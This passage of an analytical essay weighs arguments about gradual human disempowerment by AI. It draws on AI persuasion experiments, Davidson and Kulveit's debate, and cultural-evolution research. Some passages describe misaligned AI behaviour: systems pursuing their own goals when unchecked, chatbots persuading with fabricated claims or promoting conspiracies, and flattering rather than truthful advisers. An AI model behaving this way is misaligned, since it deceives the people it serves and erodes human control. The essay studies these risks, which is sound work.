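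His reply is convincing for investments, where a saver can compare the returns. Nobody can check a sermon this way, so the preacher's character probably matters more. But if AI sermons slowly led a congregation astray, its members could not detect it the way a saver detects poor returns.

### How far a conversation can move one person

In Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), an interview for El País, Harari warns that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath". The best-supported part of his case concerns AI's ability to persuade people in conversation, which researchers have tested.

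*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was an early landmark. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence suited to each person, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% among those who discussed the theory, and the effect lasted at least two months.

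In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening of participants did not match the published description, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September still show a reduction of about 20%, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments, so it is probably sound.

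AI can also argue people into believing a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against. However, a later correction reversed the effect, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

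*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion about ordinary political questions. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

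*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, however, it did no better than the coached debaters.

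In his essay, Harari predicted that AI would persuade through intimacy and precisely honed messages. So far, AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying more facts, or things that look like facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. However, these conversations typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes, which is too short for much of a relationship to form, so Harari could still be right about AI companions that people confide in for months.

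Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, a median of ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation has little lasting effect, but a daily chatbot user has hundreds of them in ten months. Whether these small lasting effects add up is unknown, and it matters more for culture than the size of the immediate effect.

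Getting people to act differs from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions the most differed from those that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

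AI also outdid professional fundraisers in the 2026 contest with skilled persuaders. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to AI gave Save the Children 14.7 pence more on average. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition or giving away some pennies is also a much smaller step than leaving a church or refusing to pay tax.

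### From opinions to institutions

Harari's argument fits elections better than most institutions, because elections turn private opinions directly into authority. In late summer 2024, a team that included David Rand had over 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversation had little effect on people who already agreed with the bot. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

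These points measure preference, not vote share, so most people whose preferences shifted would probably still vote as before, but the rest could decide a close election. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist quoted in Science News, calls persuasive fabrications by chatbots "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

In all these experiments, however, researchers told the AI which side to take. The results are evidence that AI is a very good tool for persuasion, but not that it is an agent, as Harari insists. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if all sides can use equally persuasive AI, power may flow to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue. That would be a serious shift of power, but from some people to others rather than to AI. For AI itself to steer institutions, its own tendencies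 would have to favour some beliefs over others, and its skill at persuasion does not show that they do.

A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and the participants in these studies were paid volunteers. People who already ask AI for advice don't have to be recruited. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose a book. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one, but between 22% and 61% did, depending on how the books were promoted. An AI that people already turn to for advice is close to what Harari calls an oracle, a single AI adviser that people consult about everything. Writing assistants may also shift opinions without anyone intending it.

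The first regulation Harari proposed in 2023 would require AI to disclose that it is AI. This would help people who want to know whom they are talking to, but it probably would not make AI much less persuasive. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI that argued against it. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the change in belief did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human. The worshippers who heard the robot preachers did care who was speaking, so religious authority seems to depend on the speaker in a way that the force of a good argument need not.

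An opinion also has to spread before it can change an institution. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments wrote mock social media posts after their conversations about conspiracy theories. Conversations arguing against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but conversations arguing for one had little effect on the posts, even though those conversations had raised belief. People may be embarrassed to share a conspiracy theory, so other beliefs could spread more easily. The experiments also persuaded people one at a time, and none tested whether persuading members of an existing group, such as a congregation or a trade union, led the group to change its rules.

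## The case that human demand and aligned AI keep culture human

The persuasion experiments measured AI's effect on people who had agreed to talk to it. In ordinary life, people also choose which songs, sermons and chatbots to spend time on, and they often pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice among the human controls that AI may weaken. Sceptics reply that consumer choice would survive because people would still have the money to spend.

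Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this reply at length, although Davidson, who also studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, calls it rough notes from a couple of days' work. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People own the companies, land and machines. When AI does all the work, the income goes to them, so they remain the buyers of culture even if AI makes all of it.
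2. People whom bad culture harms visibly do badly and lose status and influence. Others, including the next generation, copy those who flourish.
3. Truthful AI advisers can warn people about dangers they haven't noticed.
4. A complete loss of human control therefore almost certainly requires misaligned AI. With aligned AI, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power.

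Davidson concedes that once AI makes human labour obsolete, culture that ruins the groups that carry it will no longer die out with them. An ideology that called for human extinction could then outlast its promoters, but Davidson expects it to fail for lack of demand, since people have strong instincts against dying. Even culture that passed only between AI systems would face some pressure from human demand, because people would rather pay for AI systems that do them good. Davidson doesn't regard any of this as conclusive.

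Davidson also thinks scenarios where all humans lose power despite AI being aligned are coherent, but roughly estimates that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A reader who gave those outcomes a 20% chance would therefore give this one 2%, which is still high for something so bad.

### Whether people would keep their money

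If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them, because anyone with enough computing power can run more copies. They would then have nothing left to save. Davidson adds that governments could tax any surplus at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that by the same logic companies could never grow, because competition would force them to spend everything they earned. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but still expected them to come close.

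Kulveit's main worry about money is that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Another co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If nobody can earn wages, a single bad government or a single fraud could ruin people permanently. This is a strong argument about how much a loss would hurt, but it gives no reason to think losses would become common.

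In the interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud said that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. They still missed out on most of the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He sees something similar in AI, since ordinary investors in 2025 could not directly buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and xAI.

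But the aristocrats lost ground to other people. A commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that rules barring ordinary people from an investment bar AI systems at least as firmly. Both examples suggest that wealth would move from some people to others. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would eventually lose even a small income.

The first step of Davidson's argument holds up fairly well for humanity as a whole but much less well for any given person, because someone who lives on wages and owns nothing would have no income from capital to spend on culture. Davidson proposes that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This could work, but only if governments set it up while voters can still force them to.

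### Whether money protects taste

Kulveit objects that Davidson thinks about culture too much like an economist. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture forms those preferences, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes what buyers want. For example, Kulveit thinks anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are.

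Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that make culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences. A co-author asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. The owners of a clickbait company control it, but they compete with other clickbait companies for attention, and none of them has to care how the result affects the audience. Ownership would keep culture human in the sense that humans profit from it, but it would not make that culture good for its audience.

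Davidson answered that ideas bad for Musk have generally reduced his power and influence. If an idea kept Musk on his phone all the time, he would achieve less and fewer people would imitate him. This is the copying mechanism in the second step, and it probably does work for some things. For example, teenagers can see that a cousin who gambles all night is broke and miserable.

However, the first two steps of Davidson's argument conflict. Today a person who wastes every day on addictive videos is likely to lose his job and the status that comes with it. If nobody works and an AI system invests everyone's savings, he could watch videos for forty years and stay as rich as his neighbour. Copying would then mainly eliminate culture that loses people money, and only slowly, since religions that ask for a tenth of people's income have lasted for centuries.

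Copying also requires people to recognise who is flourishing. They can easily tell that someone is hungry or in debt, but it is harder to judge whether someone has good friendships. Suppose AI companions persuade many people that a good life is one without conflict. A woman who never quarrels with anybody because she talks only to her companion would look like a success, and others would copy her. Davidson's mechanism would then spread the change it was supposed to stop.

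No one knows how often this would happen. It is hard to convince people that pain, loneliness and illness aren't bad, so there are limits to how far culture can change their idea of flourishing. The mechanism should therefore protect people best against culture that hurts them quickly and obviously, and least against slow changes in what they admire.

### A small niche and a valuable veto

Duvenaud accepts that AI will keep making culture for people as long as people have resources. He thinks this niche will be "very small in relative terms" beside the culture that machines make for each other, which will also change faster. He fears that the larger system could overwhelm the niche in many ways.

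The niche is not in danger just because it is small. Chamber music is a tiny part of world culture, and its listeners are fine. If human spending on culture tripled while machines came to produce 99 times as much culture for each other, people would be disempowered in relative terms, because their share would fall to 1%, but they would have three times as much of what they like. Duvenaud's argument for absolute disempowerment also requires people to lose their property or legal protection, and he acknowledges that the niche could last if property rights hold and people keep control of their institutions.

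His other reply, which doesn't depend on size, is that while people still have votes or vetoes that matter, there will be "immense selection pressure" to change their minds, or to build machines that can pass for people and vote in their place. If a town has to approve every new data centre, for example, any company that wants one has a reason to pay for films, news and chatbots that make the residents more willing, even if nobody at the company dislikes them. If some of that culture works, the company gets its data centre and can afford to pay for more.

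A commenter on Davidson's notes gave a good reason to doubt that money would win such a contest. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because he was far wittier than the few humorists who sided with the aristocracy. AI could make wit plentiful. Suppose groups that favour humans pay for 1% of the AI systems that make content, and groups that favour AI pay for the rest. If 1% is enough to make content about as engaging as it can get, both sides will be equally entertaining and people can pick the message they prefer.

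This would weaken Duvenaud's reply a lot, but only if there is a ceiling on how engaging content can be and people come across both kinds. If AI systems also decide what appears in people's feeds, people may never see the 1%. Duvenaud's reply also has a gap, because it depends on persuasion lasting. Most of the persuasive effect of a single AI conversation wears off within months, and nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations add up.

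### Whether solving alignment would solve the problem

The two sides partly mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misaligned AI if "aligned" means roughly that an AI system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, Kulveit agrees that alignment would solve the problem. They also disagree on substance, since even under the weaker definition Davidson would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

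The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection in an online exchange with the paper's authors. His argument assumes that developers can align each AI system with the person it serves at little extra cost. Shareholders, board members or politicians could then ask their AI systems where a new way of running things would lead before adopting it. If the answer was that they would lose all their power, they would choose something else. Greenblatt thinks self-interest is enough to make them do this, without any global agreement.

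One of the authors answered with a simple model. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI systems, and whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, but insist on staying in charge. The author predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

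Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, B loses almost nothing. Its AI can compete exactly as A's does, use a tiny share of its resources to keep the people alive, and let them decide how to use what it wins. B then has almost a 50% chance of winning.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. A month's extra work on alignment means that B wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which is 2/6 of the cases. If that work succeeds half the time, the chance that B wins with its people in charge is

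2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Greenblatt argued that the people in B lose out here because they failed to align their AI and A didn't try, and that this is a different problem from gradual disempowerment.

The calculation assumes that alignment delays B only once. If aligning each new generation of AI delayed B by another month, B would keep falling behind. A co-author told Davidson that his "true objection" was that a method of aligning AI may exist, but competition may stop people from using it if it makes their AI much less capable. So much of the dispute depends on whether safety sets a developer back once or permanently, which is a technical question that arguments about culture can't settle.

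Kulveit answers that companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and deploy most AI. He imagines a wise and harmless AI adviser confirming that its user's country is heading for disempowerment and needs massive reform. The adviser then apologises that it can't help anyone destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly suspects that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about who is included in the "we" that AI will be aligned with.

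Duvenaud calls aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he expects governments to keep fully loyal AI for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted versions, because no government wants its citizens to have perfect help organising a protest. He also points out that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they may have done before the First World War. On a smaller scale, the people who make clickbait and the people who watch it may both know that it wastes time, but a creator who switches to long educational videos loses views, and giving each creator an aligned AI wouldn't change that.

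People also ignore good advice. A co-author asked Davidson why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers, and cited Steven Byrnes's phrase "conservation of wisdom", the idea that an AI system that serves unwise people's preferences won't make them wiser. Davidson thought this was a fair point about futures that are merely much worse than they could have been, but a weaker one about futures in which everyone dies. A warning that culture will be shallower in thirty years is much easier to ignore than a warning that everyone will starve.

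### Davidson's own case for the other side

Davidson also tried to make the case for gradual disempowerment as convincing as possible. In one version, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the companies' models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they pursue worthless goals of their own when they can do so without consequences. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind.

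People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They decide that an AI system's goal of making paperclips may have some merit, or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer AI that plays down the danger, and they see warnings from the minority who use truthful AI as attacks on their status. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that keep more than 99% of the value.

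Davidson found this coherent but doubted that culture would change so much, since radical changes often come from an older generation dying, and people may soon live much longer. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and drift away from the places where culture is made, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone. Davidson also suspected that half-aligned AI wouldn't last, since millions of AI researchers thinking more than 100 times as fast as people would have years to improve it.

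In the other version, developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery. Companies persuade themselves that their flattering product is honest, so even their own staff get no warning. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still not a major threat, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that honesty may carry over to other subjects, and employees have strong reasons to want the truth. This version is the strongest challenge to the sceptical case, because the advisers still fail even though people keep their money and developers know how to make AI truthful.

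### Power in a few human hands

Even if the sceptics are right about alignment, most people may still lose out. Davidson thinks a small elite could end up with nearly everything without plotting to, just by letting markets and cultural change take their course. Human demand would still shape culture, but most of that demand would come from a few owners. If a thousand families held most of the world's wealth, AI systems would make culture to suit them, and everyone else would get whatever was cheap or whatever the families wanted them to see.

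Kulveit doubts that even the elite would be safe, because the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what they collect. A commenter objected that the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by some prudent surrenders. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it.

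Another co-author thinks rulers might knowingly accept a bad deal, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI does as it pleases. Davidson answered that they could instead hand power to an AI that represents their interests. This is hard to rebut if such an AI exists and costs no more. A few dozen people with the best advice in the world should also be able to coordinate more easily than eight billion. The elite's position therefore looks fairly secure without misaligned AI, though that doesn't protect anyone else.

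### The demand for concrete steps

Many critics complain that the scenarios are too abstract. One asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. A commenter on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* wanted detailed examples. If somebody says that the state will handle the problem, for instance, the commenter would have them describe what the state might look like in five years.

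Kulveit's list of scenarios, which runs from successionism to pleasure machines, is only a partial answer because it mostly describes where culture could end up, not how it would get there. The exception is a story Kulveit took from another commenter on the Xhosa essay, in which people copy their minds into computers when they die. The copies are exposed to many ideas competing for resources, which living people own. A widow might then be urged to sign over her house by a thousand copies of her husband, each thinking a thousand times as fast as she does.

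This has actual steps, but it needs a technology that doesn't exist. Another commenter on *Shell Games and Flinches* said that any detailed story is very unlikely when the future is this uncertain, and gave their own attempt a 0.1% chance. That is a fair reason for not predicting the route, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a single route in which every step looks plausible, which is all the critics asked for.

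A related objection is that wasting one's wealth under the influence of culture is a matter of degree. A commenter compared four imaginary people. Amy does worst, because AI-made culture leads her to lose control of her resources. Bob keeps control of his but uses them poorly, Charles does much better, and Dorothy better still. The commenter argued that the gap between Bob and Charles is 99 times as important as the gap between Amy and Bob, so helping everyone choose more wisely would be better than treating Amy's fate as a special crisis. However, Bob can still change his mind and use his resources better, which Amy may no longer be able to do.

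Another commenter in the same discussion thought that people who still had money could easily keep harmful AI culture out of their lives, unless AI became superhumanly persuasive. Someone replied that the philosopher Will MacAskill isn't superhumanly persuasive, yet he helped convince many people to give money and careers to unselfish causes, and that advanced AI should be at least as good at this. The example supports the claim that ideas can change how people use a lot of wealth. It is weaker evidence of harm, since most of those donors would probably say they spent their money well.

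### Safety that depends on another system

Kulveit's "shell game" is the habit of assuming that some other part of society will keep one's own part safe. A Belgian commenter on the Xhosa essay unintentionally gave a clear example. He argued that even if his labour becomes worthless, he has savings that pay dividends, the police will stop anyone who tries to take his savings, and a government that let robots steal from people would lose the next election. Each step is sensible, but the last depends on what voters want, and that depends on culture, which the money was supposed to protect.

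Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state shouldn't keep each other healthy, given that they start out in reasonable shape. A co-author thinks they could just as easily drag each other down. Depending on each other doesn't necessarily make them weak, but AI would put pressure on all three at once by taking away people's wages, their power to strike and much of their role in making culture.

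One reason to think people might keep their influence is that modern economies already support huge numbers of people who don't work. When a reader of *Shell Games and Flinches* asked why, another answered that those who work care about those who don't. Workers support pensions, for example, partly because they care about their own parents. AI systems have no such family ties, so this protection would last only as long as people, or AI systems that cared about the same people, still decided who gets what.

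## The case that human culture was never reliably aligned

Foot-binding in China challenges the argument's historical premise, that culture's dependence on people kept it partly tied to their interests. For roughly a thousand years, many mothers folded their young daughters' toes under the sole and bound the feet tightly, often breaking bones, because a girl with natural feet was hard to marry off well. Family ties did not protect these girls. If culture could do this for so long when only people carried it, there may be little protection for AI to remove.

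### Survival, wants and welfare

People who call a culture "aligned" may mean at least three things:

- It helps the group that holds it to survive, grow or replace other groups.
- It gives people what they want.
- It is good for them.

Foot-binding was terrible for girls. Yet Chinese society survived it and remained one of the largest on earth, and the practice gave many parents what they wanted, given what other families were doing.

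Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as satisfying what people want, but their discussion of culture is mostly about welfare. They rely on the idea that communities with ruinous customs lose out to others, which directly supports only a claim about survival. Their comparison with animals connects survival to welfare well enough for hunger and disease, which are bad for both people and their communities. It helps much less with whether a wife may leave her husband or a son may choose his trade, because societies have lasted for centuries whether or not they allowed these things.

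A custom can spread for reasons that have little to do with people's welfare. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) describes two cattle-keeping peoples in what is now South Sudan, the Nuer and the Dinka. The Nuer's customs about bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family gives the bride's, helped them maintain larger tribes, so they could send more men into a fight. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many of them. This military advantage explains why the Nuer customs spread, but it isn't evidence that people were happier under them.

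### How harmful customs spread and last

Boyd and Richerson's models start from the fact that copying other people is usually sensible. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* describes European explorers who ran out of food in Australia in 1860. Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo, and the explorers learned to bake something similar. But they didn't know the elaborate preparation that makes nardoo digestible and removes its toxins, so they grew weaker as they ate it, and some died. Someone who had copied every step would have been safe without knowing what any step was for. But the same habit also leads people to copy useless and harmful steps.

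If children learned only from their parents, a custom that led people to have fewer children would be passed on to fewer people. But people also learn from friends, teachers and celebrities, so someone with no children can pass on habits to thousands. Richerson and colleagues warn that copying peers can favour "pathogenic cultural variants", which spread from person to person like a cold. Vallinder adds that people copy the prestigious too freely, for example when they buy products because a celebrity endorses them.

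Punishment can keep a bad custom in place. If neighbours punish anyone who breaks a rule, each person has a reason to obey it, whatever the rule is. Vallinder notes that such arrangements can sustain behaviour that benefits nobody. A Chinese family that didn't bind its daughter's feet could ruin her chances of marriage, so even parents who hated footbinding had a reason to continue it.

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton made the best-known case that this happens often. In *Sick Societies* (1992), he criticised his colleagues for assuming that any lasting custom must do some good, and collected examples of small societies that had kept up feuds, witch-killings and genital cutting for generations. He also discussed the Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom rising seas cut off from the mainland some 10,000 years ago. They later stopped eating fish and making bone tools, and had no neighbours who might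 have replaced them or taught them these practices again.

Edgerton's examples don't show how common harmful customs were. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had good reason to give up fish, because seals and other foods gave them more fat for their effort. Many early accounts of small societies come from missionaries and colonial officials, who had reasons to dwell on cruelty. But a few clear cases, such as foot-binding, are enough to support his main point that a custom's age doesn't prove its usefulness.

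The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson puts more trust in old cultures. *Human Cultures Are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level* compares them with biological species, which must be well adapted to their surroundings to exist. Wilson still expects some traits to be accidents, by-products or leftovers from earlier conditions, and would test each trait separately. He and Edgerton could both be right, because a society with productive farms and a capable state can survive with some very bad customs, which will last as long as the society does.

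### How slowly selection between groups works

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast selection between groups could work. Peter Turchin summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples, the figure was 18%. Typically, a clan lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a single helpful custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in this way.

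A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that clans fail only if they lack some helpful custom, that a share *e* of those clans fails in each generation, and that the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows each generation by a factor of

1 / (1 − *e*)

The table uses the lowest, median and highest rates from New Guinea for *e*.

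| Clans without the custom that fail per generation | Time for the custom to spread from 1% to 90% of clans | Clans still without it after 50 years, if half lacked it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | about 10,500 years | 49% |
| 16.7% | about 930 years | 41% |
| 31.3% | about 450 years | 32% |

The assumptions are generous, because real clans also lose wars through bad luck, poor land or a lack of allies. Turchin points out that clans are also very small. Whole peoples with their own language disappear far more slowly, which is why New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea records contain little information on which customs won. The rates therefore set an upper limit on how fast selection could have worked, but they don't show that it favoured anything helpful.

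The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection works well on culture. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he thinks people usually combine what they learn from many others with what they find out for themselves, so a custom has no clear "parent" from which to inherit an advantage.

Groups can also change by imitating each other, without a war. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* counts this imitation as a form of selection, citing lobster fishers who see radio antennas on their neighbours' boats and buy radios too. Such changes can happen within a few years, and they give people some of what they want. But imitation works best for things that outsiders can see. The same study notes that a good bookkeeping system might never spread this way, because nobody outside the group would notice it. The harm a custom does inside a family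 is often just as hard for outsiders to see.

Selection by group failure can't have done much to test recent norms, such as expectations about retirement, divorce or children's phone use, which are mostly less than a century old. Even at the highest rate in the table, a third of clans would still lack a helpful custom after 50 years, and modern nations disappear much less often than New Guinea clans. If these recent norms suit people reasonably well, it is probably because people chose them, argued about them or copied them from places that seemed to be doing well.

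### Hanson's argument that culture is already drifting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks modern culture has lost most of what kept it adaptive, and that AI didn't cause the loss. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a driver. A car stays on the road only if its speed, the bends in the road and the driver's reactions stay within limits. Culture likewise stays adaptive only if cultures vary enough and face enough selection, relative to how fast their surroundings and their own norms change.

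Hanson thinks conditions for cultural selection were good three hundred years ago, when hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that went wrong. Since then, they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace, health and wealth, he says, "cultures hardly ever die anymore". The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and the people we most admire are activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

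Hanson exempts technology and business practices, where individuals and firms can easily try something different and innovation is faster than ever. He sees the problem in norms that one person can't easily change, such as when people are expected to marry or how long they stay in education. He compares these norms to the features that define a species. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, he believes evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

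Some evidence supports his claim about speed. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* compares estimates of how often customs changed, which researchers get by mapping customs onto family trees of languages. For 48 traits among Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European speakers, the median was 2.9 changes per 10,000 years, or about one every 3,400 years. These are broad traits, such as whether a couple lives with the husband's family or the wife's, so the figure misses many smaller changes. Still, selection that takes 500 to 1,000 years could keep up with change at that pace, but not with norms that change within a lifetime.

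In Hanson's account, drift can be a random walk or a return to an older human nature. Farming societies trained people to work hard, obey and fight. With less pressure on them, people are going back to the habits of foragers, with more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and fertility.

This list shows why "maladaptive" is a weak criticism. Most people would welcome more leisure and democracy and less war. Culture may have become worse at helping groups survive and multiply but better at giving people what they want, and quite possibly better for them. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants should want those descendants to exist. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't settle how much leisure or freedom to give up for it.

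### Falling fertility

Hanson's clearest example is the fall in birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and he expects them to dominate the world in a few centuries, much as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire. If the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America kept growing at that rate, they would pass eight billion in just under 300 years. Hanson then expects these groups to grow rich and peaceful, merge into another world culture and start drifting themselves.

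Few trends last 300 years, though, and groups that grow this much usually run short of farmland, lose more of their young people or change their habits. The success of the Amish also shows that selection hasn't stopped. Hanson agrees that differences in fertility are still a pressure, but he thinks they take centuries to have much effect.

Low fertility may come from strong selection on ideas rather than from drift. Ideas about careers, travel and self-development spread through schools, films and friends, and people without children have more time to spread them. If that is why birth rates fell, selection on ideas doesn't favour having children. This matters for the argument about AI because stronger selection could help only if the problem is that selection is weak. If selection already favours ideas that harm the people who hold them, strengthening it would make things worse.

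A simpler explanation for falling fertility is that contraception and better jobs let women have the number of children they want. On that view, the decline is a success for culture under Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment. The success is probably only partial, since people in many rich countries have fewer children than they say they would like.

### What Hanson expects from AI

Hanson sees no easy solution to cultural drift. Splitting the world into many isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be terrible. Like Davidson, he expects human-level AI systems to earn little more than their running costs, as would "ems", emulations of human brains running on computers. Such poverty would make competition between groups harsh again, but it would add to selection on culture only if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures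 independently of human ones. Elsewhere he is a bit more hopeful about solving cultural drift if human-level AI arrives before our civilisation declines.

So one of Hanson's possible remedies is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They could agree that selection among independent AI cultures would favour whatever kept those cultures going. This might restore growth and innovation, but it would protect humans only if the AI cultures still needed them or had some other reason to look after them.

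### Whether a weak limit still matters

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of the case against human culture. They write that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, and that societies can change for the worse within a few years. They reply that culture still depended on people, so ideologies hostile to all human beings, though possible, were unlikely to last long enough to do the most harm.

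The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, are a mild example of this limit. They had several thousand members in America in the 1840s and have only a handful today. They lasted this long by attracting converts and taking in orphans, so they depended on other people having children. If everyone had become a Shaker, humanity would have died out within about a century.

Foot-binding and most of the customs Edgerton described were not destructive enough to reach this limit. People who followed them suffered, but most lived to adulthood, worked and raised children. A limit that rules out only the most destructive customs would not prevent these, so their survival for centuries is no evidence that the limit is missing. For the same reason, losing the limit might have little effect on ordinary cultural harm but make the worst possible outcome much worse.

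However, this limit protects only the people who follow a custom, not their victims. Slave-trading states prospered for centuries. Even a custom that ruins its own followers can kill many of them before it dies out, as the Xhosa cattle-killing did.

### Whether people can reform culture on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture, unlike natural evolution, is "reflective". People can criticise a custom, teach their children something else and campaign against it before it destroys its followers.

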